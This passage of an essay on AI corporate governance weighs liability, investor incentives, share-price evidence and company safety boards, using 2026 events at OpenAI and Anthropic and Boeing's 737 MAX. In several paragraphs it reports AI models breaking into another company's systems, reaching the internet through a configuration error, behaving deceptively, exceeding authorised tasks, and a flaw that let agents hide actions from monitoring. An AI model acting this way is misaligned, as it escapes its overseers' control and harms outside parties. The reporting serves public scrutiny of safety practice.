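Shavell found that the problem is smaller if a company has to pay only when it was negligent, meaning it took less than proper care. If courts regard the $8 billion of safety work as proper care, the company can escape liability by doing it, and it is worth spending $8 billion to avoid an expected loss of $10 billion. However, the company would still release the model, and the remaining risk would cost outsiders an expected $50 billion that the company would never have to pay. Courts would also have to decide what proper care means for a technology with few settled standards.

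Insurance could close the gap, but the company has little reason to buy it. Full cover would cost about $100 billion, and nine-tenths of that would pay for damage the company could not have paid for itself. A government could require companies to buy insurance or to hold enough assets to cover the harm they might do. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, points out that asset requirements can keep out companies that ought to be allowed to operate, and that compulsory insurance can make companies less careful if insurers cannot see what precautions the companies take. In this example, an asset requirement of $10 trillion would probably shut out every AI developer.

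Shareholders are also protected by limited liability. If the company cannot pay its victims, they normally cannot claim the shareholders' homes, savings or other investments, so shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares. A leading developer could realistically be worth $1 trillion. Anthropic's shares were worth roughly $1.63 trillion on 3 December 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. Victims would probably collect much less than a company's market value, since most of a young company's value consists of hoped-for profits that a disaster would wipe out.

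Share prices should follow the same arithmetic. If investors knew all these figures and the company was worth $1 trillion, unexpected news of the release should raise its value by $10 billion, or 1%. If the directors then cancelled the release to protect outsiders, the price should fall back. It would move this way even though investors understood the danger, because they would bear only a tenth of the harm.

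### Owners of the whole market

Many investors own a slice of nearly every listed company, often through an index fund, so a disaster that one company causes can hurt them through the others. If 30% of the $10 trillion of harm fell on other companies in their portfolio, those companies' expected loss would be $30 billion. Adding the $10 billion that the AI company itself expects to lose brings the total to $40 billion, twice the $20 billion gain. A fund that owns 5% of every company would gain $1 billion and lose an expected $2 billion, so it should vote against the release.

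| Whose losses count | Gain | Expected loss | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's shareholders, looking only at that company | $20 billion | $10 billion | +$10 billion |
| Owners of the whole market | $20 billion | $40 billion | −$20 billion |
| Society | $20 billion | $100 billion | −$80 billion |

This argument does not require investors to care about strangers, as Hart and Zingales's proposal for shareholder votes does. *Controlling Externalities* (2021) links the growing interest in such ideas to the harm companies do and to worries that governments regulate it too little.

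Condon (2021), in *Externalities and the Common Owner*, uses the argument to explain why large investors have pressed oil companies to cut emissions, even where this could lower those companies' profits. She imagines the asset manager BlackRock forcing Chevron and Exxon to cut their emissions by 40%, and their shares falling by 20%. BlackRock's clients would lose $6.3 billion on the two companies. But Condon estimates, using a standard model of climate economics, that the clients would avoid $9.7 billion of damage to their other holdings.

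Condon acknowledges that this is an oversimplification, and the result depends on how far the two share prices fall. If they fell by 31% instead of 20%, BlackRock's clients would lose slightly more than they saved. But some investors have behaved as she would expect. By 2019, 360 institutions managing $34 trillion had pledged to press companies for emissions targets. Condon also observes that shareholders with large stakes in a single company seem less willing to support climate resolutions than diversified investors in the same company.

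Tallarita (2023), in *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy*, is sceptical that pressure from index funds will work. He examined 253 oil, gas and coal companies in a global share index. In two-thirds of them, insiders owned more than 5% of the shares, and he thinks such insiders can frustrate the funds. AI developers are even better protected from this pressure. An index fund that decided from the table above to vote against a release would lose at Meta, SpaceX, Anthropic or OpenAI, where founders, a trust or a foundation have control.

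Tallarita's second objection is that an index fund loses money when a disaster reduces corporate profits, but not when somebody dies, loses a home or closes a small shop. The fund also depends much more on some countries than on others. India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America have 52% of the world's population but account for only 8% of the revenues of the companies in BlackRock's thirty largest exchange-traded funds. An attack on water plants there could kill thousands of people and hardly affect the funds.

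The diversified owner's vote depends on the proportion of harm that reaches the portfolio. If it were 5% instead of 30%, other companies' expected loss would be $5 billion. Adding the AI company's own $10 billion expected loss brings the total to $15 billion, which is less than the $20 billion gain, so the owner would vote for the release. The break-even proportion is 10%, and nobody can reliably estimate the actual proportion for a disaster that has never happened.

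Tallarita also criticises how investors value the distant future. At a discount rate of 2% a year, a fund that owns 1% of the world economy would pay up to $809 million in 2023 to bring companies $1 trillion of benefits in 2150. At 7%, which is closer to the rate in stock markets, it would pay no more than $2 million. This objection is weaker for AI if the danger is near, because at 7% investors would still value a $10 billion loss five years away at about $7 billion.

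Conflicts among a fund manager's clients are harder to dismiss. Suppose a technology fund owns 5% of the AI company and 1% of every other company. It expects the release to bring a net gain of $500 million on the AI company and a loss of $300 million on the others, so its investors would want to vote yes. The same manager may also run a whole-market fund whose investors would want to vote no. Tallarita found a similar conflict among the index funds with the largest holdings in Exxon, many of which would lose money if their managers supported a climate measure that helped the market as a whole.

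The managers themselves have little to gain from opposing a release. If a manager charges clients 0.05% a year, saving them $1 billion brings it an extra $500,000 a year. It might have to spend that much to work out whether the model is dangerous, and opposing the release would risk annoying a company whose business it wants.

These investors' recent behaviour is another reason not to rely on them. The major fund firms have reduced their support for many shareholder resolutions on subjects such as climate change, according to CNA's *Microsoft to keep shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (2026). *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes a backlash against social and environmental commitments, and cites a 2023 report in which BlackRock's chief executive said the firm was not the "environmental police". The financial case for limiting climate damage did not disappear in those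 years. If funds retreated under political pressure, they might do so again when a president wants American companies to win an AI race.

Investors may also be unable to profit from predicting the worst disasters. An investor who thinks others underestimate a danger can borrow shares, sell them and buy them back for less when the bad news arrives. Such bets normally help bring prices into line with what people know. But if the disaster would close the markets or kill her, she loses money when it doesn't happen and can't collect when it does. Moving her savings into cash or bonds wouldn't protect her either if they would become worthless too. Share prices can therefore stay high while many investors privately think the danger is serious. These investors still have a reason to vote on their fears, because a vote can help prevent the disaster.

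### Twenty releases without a disaster

A company accused of recklessness may point out that none of its products has caused a catastrophe. If it has made twenty releases, and each carried a 1% risk of disaster, the chance of getting through all twenty without one would be 82%. If each carried a 0.01% risk, the chance would be 99.8%. The clean record therefore favours the lower risk by only about 1.2 to 1. Someone who thought the two figures equally likely beforehand should now give the lower one a 55% chance of being right.

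In the earlier example, a release with a 0.01% risk costs society an expected $1 billion, which is well justified by the $20 billion gain. If the risk is 1%, the expected cost is $100 billion and the release should not go ahead. Twenty earlier releases without harm barely help to show which of the two risks is the real one.

It would take about 300 releases without a disaster for the evidence to favour the lower risk by 20 to 1. But if the risk were 1%, there would be a 95% chance of at least one disaster in 300 releases. The releases would also have to be alike, because the safe release of 300 models that could not break into a water plant is very little evidence about the first one that can.

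Near misses are more useful evidence because they happen more often. Suppose a serious near miss, such as a model getting into an outside computer system without doing damage, follows one release in five at a dangerous company and one in 500 at a safe one. Twenty releases without a near miss would then be more than 80 times as likely at the safe company. This evidence is reliable only if the company looks for near misses and reports them honestly, so mandatory incident reports could be a better guide to its safety than years of rising profits.

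### The vote on Microsoft's customers

Shareholder votes are more direct evidence of what investors want than share prices are. In 2025 a group of Microsoft's shareholders asked the company to report on how well it guards against human rights abuses, and whether customers such as armed forces misuse its AI and cloud services to commit them. The request concerned harm to outsiders, since the victims may have no connection with Microsoft. The proposal won more than 26% of the vote, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), a statement by its supporters.

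A Catholic religious order and 55 other shareholders have filed the proposal again for Microsoft's meeting on 8 December 2026. Together they own more than $300 million of stock, compared with $80 million for the 60 who filed it in 2025. Microsoft's board recommends that shareholders reject it and three other proposals, including one on data activities in conflict regions (AktienCheck's *Microsoft Aktie* (2026)).

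Microsoft made a profit of $133.7 billion in its last financial year, so the 2025 filers' stake was worth less than a quarter of one day's profit. Almost all the support must therefore have come from other investors, which suggests that concern about misuse extends beyond a few activists. However, the proposal fell far short of a majority even though it asked only for a report, not for Microsoft to give up a contract or withdraw a product. Investors who would not ask for a report seem unlikely to reject a release worth $20 billion, although some may have cared about the abuses but thought a report would be useless.

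The result also does not show why people voted for the report. Some may have wanted to protect the victims, and others to protect Microsoft from lawsuits or a damaged reputation. Condon notes that investors who want a company to stop harming others may argue that their demands would benefit it, whatever their real reason.

Comparing such votes between companies requires care, because a founder's shares can hide what the other investors think. According to Investor Advocates for Social Justice, 56% of the investors in the software company Palantir who were not insiders voted for an assessment of its effect on human rights. If Meta's shareholders other than Zuckerberg supported a child safety proposal by the same margin and he opposed it, it would get only about 22% of all the votes, because he casts 60%. To match Microsoft's 26%, it would need support from about 65% of the others.

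Counting votes can also understate investors' influence, because companies sometimes agree to a demand before the meeting. In 2018, shareholders withdrew 12 of 20 proposals asking energy companies to study how they would fare if governments limited global warming to two degrees, because the boards had agreed to their demands. Condon treats withdrawn proposals as one of the best signs of success. But oil companies could satisfy those investors with a study, and investors would find it much harder to get a company to agree quietly to hold back a profitable AI model.

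American shareholders may soon find it harder to make such proposals. In September 2026 Paul Atkins, chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), proposed to end the agency's oversight of shareholder proposals and leave it to state officials. Critics told reporters that this would sideline individual investors, unions and religious groups like the one behind the Microsoft proposal. CNA reported that Microsoft has promised Paul Chesser, a conservative activist, that it will keep its existing eligibility rules for another year. After that, its shareholders may have to rely on the company's goodwill or on state law.

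### How shares react to AI incidents

Researchers use event studies to measure how investors respond to news. They estimate how much a share's price would have changed without the news, usually from the movement of the whole market, and call the rest of the change its abnormal return. If a share that normally moves in line with the market falls by 5% on a day when the market falls by 2%, its abnormal return is −3%.

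Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, studied 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that the failures reduced the companies' value. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports an average abnormal loss of 21% at five US financial companies, but one company in serious trouble could account for much of that average.

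These studies show that investors expect some AI failures to cost a company money, but not that share prices fall by as much as the harm. A bank's customers can leave or sue if its AI system mishandles their accounts. People who lose their water supply because a stranger used an AI model in an attack have no business to take away from the developer, and may never find out which model was used. If investors expect the developer to pay nothing, its share price should not fall, no matter how many people the attack hurts.

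If investors dislike a risk, they should demand higher returns for holding shares that are sensitive to it. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, used 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 to track news about different AI risks, then tested whether shares that moved with each kind of news earned unusual returns. Only news classed as misinformation had a reliable effect. The shares most sensitive to this news earned about 0.5% a month more than the least sensitive, after adjusting for other known influences on returns.

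Even this result may have little to do with the harm misinformation causes. Shen found that most of the articles behind the largest peaks were about AI policy, such as the EU's AI Act and American executive orders. Shen thinks investors were reacting to how clear the rules were, which affects companies' costs and investment plans.

Shen used a classification that puts failures of AI systems themselves, including severe ones, in a separate category. The method did not produce a usable measure of news about these failures, so the study could not test whether investors demand a return for bearing that risk, and it does not show that they ignore it. The method also depends on some shares being more exposed than others, so a danger that threatened all companies equally would be hard to detect.

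Investors respond to what AI systems can do. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) compares returns on shares that tend to rise when AI stocks do with returns on other shares. The gap was wider than usual around the dates when Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI released major models. The gap would widen if most releases bring companies profits and the possible harm falls mainly on other people, but it would also widen if the releases were safe. The finding therefore cannot show that investors overlooked a danger.

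Measurement problems make individual events even harder to interpret. An incident at one developer might raise its rivals' shares because customers switch to those companies, or lower them because investors expect stricter regulation. Either reaction would distort a comparison between the developer's shares and an index that includes the rivals. *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026), by the consultancy Brattle, warns that such spillovers can make the effect of news look larger or smaller than it was.

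Investors' expectations can also differ from what happens. *Event Studies*, a textbook chapter, cites research on company takeovers which found that the share price reaction to an announcement was unrelated to later measures of whether the deal created value. Investors can learn from many past takeovers but have far less experience to help them judge whether an AI release will cause a disaster, so there is little reason to expect their first reaction to a release to be more accurate.

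### OpenAI's valuation and Anthropic's first two weeks

OpenAI had no public share price in July 2026, when a group of its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investors had valued OpenAI at $852 billion earlier in the year. But a private company gets a new valuation only when investors negotiate a purchase of its shares, which may be months after an incident. By then its revenue, its products and market conditions have changed too. Even a much higher valuation afterwards would show only that investors still expected to make money, not that they thought the break-in was harmless.

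Anthropic's shares have traded daily since 19 November, which should make investors' reactions easier to see. That day, Dario Amodei promised that the company would take as long as necessary to make its systems safe and would "not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). The shares opened 34% above their $83 offer price. The promise evidently did not deter investors, but they may have doubted it or thought that a reputation for safety would attract customers.

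The share price closed at $97.17 on the first day, fell as low as $73.85 on 25 November and recovered to $106.45 by the close on 30 November, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Is Following SpaceX's Path. Should Investors Be Concerned?* (2026). On 3 December it closed at $121.04. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reported that investors were worried about the cost of AI infrastructure and whether future profits would justify it. Anthropic alone has nearly $900 billion in computing commitments. The investors' worries were about the size of G, the company's gain, not about harm to other people.

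During the recovery, news came out that Amodei had said Anthropic would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to strengthen security and alignment. Pre-training is the first and usually longest stage of training. On Monday 30 November, as this news circulated, the shares rose about 16% from Friday's close of $91.88. The rise does not by itself show that investors reward caution.

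But MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up* (2026), which classed the delay as neutral news, gave other reasons for the rise. Anthropic's revenue was growing fast, the shares of other AI companies were recovering, and investors expected Anthropic to join the MSCI indexes, which would require index funds to buy its shares. finanzen.at's *Anthropic Just Got More Good News. Is the AI Stock a Buy?* (2026) credited the later gains partly to favourable analyst ratings and Anthropic's research on cryptography.

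The delay may have lowered the price by a few per cent, raised it slightly or had no effect, and it is impossible to tell which from a 16% rise. In the example at the start, a release that cost society an expected $100 billion moved the company's value by only 1%. A change that small would be very hard to detect in shares that can move more than ten times as much in a day.

Six weeks is also an easy test of investors' patience, since Anthropic's existing models bring in about $17 billion a quarter in the meantime. Cancelling a profitable product would be a harder test, particularly if the company announced it on a day without other important news. If the shares fell, that would show that investors expected the decision to lose them money. The directors would have known that when they made the decision, and the fall would not be evidence that they had misjudged the danger.

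## Can a mission body hold out against staff, capital and rivals?

If a foundation, a trust or a group of founders controls the seats on an AI company's board, its directors have little to fear from a falling share price or a hostile shareholder vote. But they still need engineers, investors and suppliers of computing power, any of whom can leave. The threat of their leaving can matter more than any vote, as OpenAI's directors learned in 2023.

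### The wrong people to guard against

The Harvard Law Review chapter *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) argues that OpenAI and Anthropic designed their safeguards against the wrong people. Hart and Zingales had described how a listed company with thousands of small shareholders drifts away from its social commitments. The founders of both AI companies guarded against this by weakening shareholders, although neither company had many small shareholders at the time. The companies had a few venture investors, as well as employees and technology companies that they paid partly in equity.

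The chapter calls these employees and suppliers "superstakeholders". They gain when profits rise, as shareholders do, but they can also cripple the company by leaving, which most shareholders can't do.

Employees who earn only a salary tend to prefer a cautious employer, because they could lose their jobs if a gamble fails and would gain little if it succeeds. Employees who also own shares have more reason to accept risk. Suppose an engineer owns $5 million of her employer's stock, and a release would raise its value by 10% but carries a 2% risk of ruining the company. She could gain $500,000, against an expected loss of $100,000. She also has little reason to fear losing her job, since other developers would hire her. OpenAI's valuation rose from $29 billion to $80 billion in about a year, so its employees' shares nearly tripled in value.

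Suppliers can be even harder to replace. Much of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI is believed to have been credits for its cloud computers. Altman told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off.

The chapter presents its explanation of why people acted as they did in 2023 as speculation, and one crisis is a small basis for a general theory. But its central point is that a board has to consider the wishes of people it cannot run the company without, whatever its charter says, and that does not depend on anyone's motives.

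### What each group can withhold

A company could weaken the threat of mass resignation by changing how it pays its staff. The chapter considers performance share units, which give employees shares after about three years, with the number depending on performance. An engineer might receive 1,200 shares if the company met its safety goals but only 600 if it had a serious accident.

Someone would have to measure safety, though, and a board that had itself drifted from the mission might set easy goals. The chapter therefore suggests an outside referee similar to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). The chapter has no good answer to the problem of timing. If the worst dangers appear after ten years, shares that employees receive after three will not make them more careful, and few people would take a job that made them wait ten years for their shares.

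Investors can put pressure on a board by refusing the next round of funding. Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute, a research group, told TIME in 2024 that Anthropic's priority was to keep up with the leading developers. If it ran out of money, he expected its board to consider concessions to a large technology company. Anthropic now has large revenues and a stock market listing, so it depends less on any single investor.

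A company could also borrow from lenders who support its mission. The chapter describes one kind of bond that the company need not repay if it meets its social goals, and another that pays low interest but turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission. With $10 billion from such bonds, a developer could pay staff and suppliers in cash, and investors who pushed it to abandon the mission would shrink their own stakes. But few lenders are likely to offer an AI developer the sums it needs on these terms.

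The threat to withhold computing is weaker if a company has several suppliers, as Anthropic does with Amazon and Google, or contracts that forbid suppliers to cut it off during a safety dispute. Long contracts also put pressure on a company to release its models, however. Anthropic's nearly $900 billion in computing commitments may secure its supply, but it will owe much of that money even if it holds back the models that were supposed to pay for the computing.

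A rival can offer jobs to a company's staff, as Microsoft did in 2023, or try to buy the company. In February 2025 a group led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI. Altman rejected the bid, but the chapter notes that it could raise the price the nonprofit should receive for giving up part of its business. A foundation can refuse to sell, but it generally cannot stop engineers from joining a competitor, because California law rarely lets employers do so and competition law restricts agreements between companies not to hire each other's staff. A safety rule that also bound the new employer would do more to reduce this threat.

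### DeepMind's request and OpenAI's deadline

Founders who seek independence after selling their company can fail to get it, as DeepMind's did. Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. DeepMind's leaders later spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. One option they considered was the kind of structure nonprofits use. In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended the talks and that DeepMind had told its staff in April.

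Google owned DeepMind and paid for its research, so it could refuse DeepMind's request for independence. The researchers could have threatened to leave, but they would have needed someone else to pay for their computers. DeepMind never got a mission body, so the case doesn't show how one performs under pressure, but it suggests that founders have to secure independence before they take the money. OpenAI and Anthropic did so, and their investors accepted those terms.

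OpenAI's investors later asked for different terms. In October 2024 they put in $6.6 billion, reportedly with a right to ask for it back if OpenAI did not change its structure within two years. In March 2025, the Japanese technology group SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion round, which could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI argued for the change by saying that donations and investments with capped returns could not pay for artificial general intelligence, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*.

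OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 gave investors much of what they wanted by replacing capped returns with ordinary shares. But the nonprofit kept control of the board through its right to choose directors, which OpenAI's first plan had not promised. The deal could not go ahead until it satisfied the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and their objections gave the nonprofit bargaining strength it might not have had alone. SoftBank still went ahead with its investment.

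### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic changed a central safety promise in February 2026 without any public revolt by its investors or staff. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards it should have in place as its models become more dangerous. The company had promised to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its ability to control them, but it rolled this back in the new version, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

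The company's reason was that the world could become less safe if one developer stopped to put safety measures in place while others carried on. The careless developers would then set the pace, and the careful one would have less influence over them. This is a serious argument, and a mission body could accept it in good faith.

Every developer can cite close rivals as a reason not to pause. Suppose three companies are within a month of one another and each finds the same danger in its next model. None has a significant lead, so under a policy like Anthropic's none of them would have to stop. The promise to pause applies only when a company is far enough ahead for pausing to be easiest, so it lapses when the race is closest, which is probably when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, warned that without fixed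 thresholds that trigger a halt, danger could build up gradually and never set off an alarm.

The previous version of the policy required the board to consult the LTBT before approving changes. If Anthropic followed that procedure, the trustees had a chance to object, but there is no known public account of what they advised. The trust did not preserve the promise. The trustees may have agreed with the change, or they may have disagreed and decided not to replace any directors over it.

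Anthropic can still pause whenever it chooses. It said in an August 2026 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had suspended some higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and in November Amodei announced the six-week delay to its next model. But dropping the promise made such pauses harder to demand. This matters more now that states such as Illinois can penalise a developer for breaking its own published safety framework, because they cannot enforce a promise the company has removed from it.

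### What OpenAI held back in 2026

OpenAI provides the best evidence that a company under commercial pressure can still slow down. On 7 August 2026 it said Astra, its next flagship model, might have critical cyberattack abilities, and delayed part of the model's development. According to Axios, this could be the first time a leading developer has committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks.

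OpenAI disclosed more on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). After its agents broke into Hugging Face, it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI said the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and that monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored.

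OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. In one set of tests without the usual safeguards, an earlier model had tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time and Astra had not tried at all, but OpenAI ran these tests itself and wanted to sell Astra.

A second pause followed in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found before resuming training on 1 October.

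During that pause, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond the tasks it was authorised to do. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

Altman also said that OpenAI would not list on the stock market in 2026. He told Fortune that, with so much happening in safety, this would be "an ill-advised moment to go public", according to Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*. The table sets out who answered publicly for each decision and what is known about the mission body's part in it:

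| Decision in 2026 | Who announced or explained it | Known part of the mission body |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause (February) | The company | Earlier policy required consultation with the LTBT; its advice is not known |
| OpenAI's first training pause (August) | Altman and the company | OpenAI's two posts name no role for the board or its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) |
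| Anthropic suspends some training environments (August) | The company | No known LTBT decision |
| OpenAI will not list in 2026 (September) | Altman | No known board vote |
| OpenAI's second training pause (September) | The company | No known SSC decision |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Head of safety systems | No known SSC decision |

Neither the SSC nor the LTBT is publicly known to have overruled management in any of these cases. They could have done so in private, since neither company publishes a full record of how it makes such decisions. The SSC might also have influenced OpenAI's managers without giving an order. If Jain's team expected the SSC to halt GPT-6.1 Astra, the team had a good reason to withdraw the model first. Outsiders couldn't distinguish this from a decision that managers reached entirely by themselves.

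The pauses show that managers will sometimes accept costly delays. They are weaker evidence that OpenAI puts its mission before profit, because an ordinary company whose software had just broken into another business would also have stopped to fix it. Lawsuits, regulators and worried customers gave OpenAI commercial reasons for caution. It could also keep selling GPT-6 Astra while it held back the successor, so it gave up only an improvement.

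In WBOI's interview *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026), Helen Toner, who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, called the September delay "a good decision". But she questioned whether the public could trust any of the leading developers to judge risk as it would wish when they had "a competitor breathing down their neck". A clearer test of the SSC would be a release that Altman wanted and the committee stopped.

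OpenAI's decision not to list is similarly ambiguous. It spares the company the pressure of quarterly results for a while, but it may frustrate employees who hope to sell their shares. The company also seems to be preparing for public investors. In July it added the heads of two banks, Nubank and BNY, to the boards of both the Foundation and the company (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Bret Taylor chairs both boards, and the appointments increased the overlap between them.

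### Staff who want to slow down

Many employees with shares have pushed against the pursuit of profit, although the theory of superstakeholders suggests they will push for it. In July 2026 staff at the leading developers signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, counted 1,386 signatories, including herself, and guessed that they made up 8–10% of all employees at these companies. Her estimate appears in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, a post on Mowshowitz's blog. Of the signatories, 394 worked at OpenAI.

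The petition does not refute the theory, because it did not ask one company to make a sacrifice alone. An OpenAI employee's shares may lose less value if the government slows every developer than if only OpenAI slows down. The signatories also did not threaten to resign, as almost all of OpenAI's staff did in 2023. A mission body that wanted to stop a release could cite the 394 as evidence of support, but it could not assume that the rest of the staff would stay.

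Staff also matter to a mission body as a source of information. In early October OpenAI dismissed Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said a manager told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, and that nobody put the reasons in writing. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor how its models reason.

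OpenAI denied this. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on sensitive information, and it alleged a "significant breach of trust" beyond what they had described. OpenAI gave no details, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

The researchers addressed their open letter to the SSC, among others. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak openly or work with outside experts. Even if the dismissals were justified, that fear would be a problem for a committee that relies on staff to report dangers. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times had reported in August that OpenAI had broken up the team that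 assessed catastrophic risks, which the company disputes. The SSC could interview safety staff without their managers present and review the dismissal of anyone who had raised a concern with it.

### If one company stops and another does not

If a mission body withstands its staff and investors and stops a release, a rival may win the customers and use the revenue to build something worse. On this view, restraint by one company loses it money without protecting anyone. After the August pause, a PYMNTS headline contrasted a company holding back with a rival pressing ahead: *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

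The objection can be right, but only when holding back makes a careless rival much more likely to release its model. Suppose a company's model carries a 1% risk of disaster and a competitor's carries a 3% risk. If the competitor will release its model regardless, the first company only adds to the danger by releasing its own. Holding back increases the danger only if it raises the chance of the competitor's release by more than 33 percentage points. Meta may have sped up for its own reasons, so the headline does not show that OpenAI's pause shifted any work to Meta.

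One reply is that a developer six months ahead can take two months to fix a problem and still release first. OpenAI's August pause gives this some support, because it lasted two weeks and the company cleared Astra for release soon afterwards. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how large its lead was or how much of it the pause used up. Anthropic's new policy also relies on having a lead, and the company may have made its promise conditional because it did not expect to have one.

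Another reply, which has stronger evidence behind it, is that a careful company sets an example that later becomes a rule. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks within about eight months of Anthropic's first policy, and California, New York and Illinois have since made such frameworks compulsory for large developers. Governments were also pressing for safeguards during those years, so Anthropic's example was probably one cause among several. A bad example can also spread, and other developers can now cite Anthropic when they make their own promises conditional.

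Finally, restraint costs a developer less when its rivals also hold back. Suppose two developers would each lose $1 billion if both delayed a release by two months, because customers would buy later. A developer that delayed alone would lose $5 billion, because its customers would switch to the other. If each expects the delay to save it $2 billion in lawsuits and damaged trust, each would agree to a joint delay but would not delay alone.

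Altman and Christiano both see a need for action beyond a single company. Altman called for common standards across the industry when he announced the August pause, and said OpenAI would act by itself in the meantime, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) subjectively estimates the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He was one of the LTBT's first trustees and now sits on the SSC. He believes a single developer can do a lot by slowing down where necessary and sharing evidence about risks, but that reducing the danger to an acceptable level would take national and international coordination.

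So far there is more agreement on the idea than evidence that it works. The leading developers are not known to have carried out a joint pause, and the White House accord is voluntary. Developers would also need a way to check that their competitors had really stopped, or had fixed what they said they had. In October METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told them it had repaired every flaw affecting the safeguards on its released products, but they had not verified the repairs. A rival deciding whether to match OpenAI's restraint would therefore have had to rely on the company's own account.

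## What aviation, nuclear power, oil and banking show

No mission body at an AI company has publicly had to stop a dangerous product, and no AI release has yet caused a disaster on the scale that OpenAI's and Anthropic's founders feared. Aviation, nuclear power, oil and banking have all had disasters, after which investigators read internal emails and questioned the people involved. The public therefore knows far more about who saw the danger in those industries and who could have acted. The companies had ordinary boards, so these cases are mainly evidence about investors, directors and outside authorities.

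### Boeing's board and the 737 MAX

In 2010 Boeing's rival Airbus announced a fuel-efficient version of its A320. A new aircraft could have taken Boeing ten years, so it put larger engines on its existing 737. Their position tended to tilt the nose of the new plane, the 737 MAX, up in flight. Boeing corrected this with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor on the outside of the plane showed that it was pointing up too steeply. MCAS relied on that one sensor, which birds, lightning or ice could damage. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings led MCAS to force two planes into dives, and 346 people died.

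Boeing's directors had the power to delay the MAX. *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021), a Delaware ruling on a lawsuit by Boeing's shareholders, describes how the board oversaw airplane safety. The account comes largely from the shareholders' complaint, which the judge had to accept as true at that stage of the case. When the board approved the plane in August 2011, no director asked how the larger engines would affect safety. None of the board's five committees was responsible for airplane safety. Employees could report concerns to an internal review board, but middle managers ran it and it had no link to the directors.

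In the summer of 2018 a manager at the MAX factory wrote to the head of the 737 programme that he was now hesitant about putting his family on a Boeing plane. He said he had seen the military shut down larger operations for less. The programme head replied that the military "isn't a profit making organization", and the directors never heard about the exchange.

Customers and investors liked the MAX. It was the fastest-selling plane in Boeing's history, and in 2018 the company had a record $101.1 billion in revenue. In February 2019, between the two crashes, chief executive Dennis Muilenburg told the directors that Boeing's stock had recently closed at an all-time high. Investors already had some warning, because the Wall Street Journal had reported three months earlier that Boeing had not told pilots about MCAS.

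The plane needed approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which could also ground it. But the FAA often let Boeing regulate itself, and Boeing did not update its safety assessment after making MCAS easier to trigger. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX fleet would have a fatal accident every two to three years if Boeing did not correct the software. It ordered new instructions for pilots and let the planes keep flying. Three days after the second crash, it became the last major regulator to ground them, but Boeing's board had still not discussed doing so.

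### The oversight duty and whom it protects

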